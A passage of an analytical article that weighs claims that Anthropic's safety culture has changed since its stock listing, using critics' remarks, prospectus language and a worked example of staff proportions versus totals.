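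Five people are a tiny sample of everyone who has worked at or with Anthropic, and former employees may remember the early days too fondly. But at least some of them could compare the company at different sizes, which most current staff can't. The spokesperson had an interest in reassuring investors, customers and recruits nine days after the listing.

Some critics outside Anthropic are much harsher. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who co-founded an organisation that sets safety benchmarks, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". This criticism is mainly about how fast Anthropic is building powerful AI, and it would apply equally if the company's internal culture had not changed since 2021.

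The prospectus warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Mowshowitz complains that it mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down how much Anthropic would sacrifice for safety, while trying to make Anthropic sound like a normal company. This may show that the listing is influencing how Anthropic talks. But lawyers write prospectuses to satisfy regulators and avoid lawsuits, so the document is a poor guide to what engineers say to each other when a test goes wrong.

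Both sides could be right about the culture. Suppose that 80% of Anthropic's first 300 employees came from the AI safety community, but only 30% of the next 4,700 did. Even if none of the original 240 had changed their minds, the community's share of staff would have fallen from 80% to 33%, and early employees would certainly notice. Yet the number of people from that community would have risen from 240 to 1,650, so the company could truthfully say that it had never had more people who cared about AI safety.

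The smaller proportion would matter most in ordinary teams. If a product team of eight once had six people who would question a rushed safety test and now has two or three, the test is more likely to go unquestioned. The larger total could still help if Anthropic puts many of those 1,650 people in roles with the authority to delay a release. It would help much less if most of them worked in a separate research group that the product teams seldom consulted.
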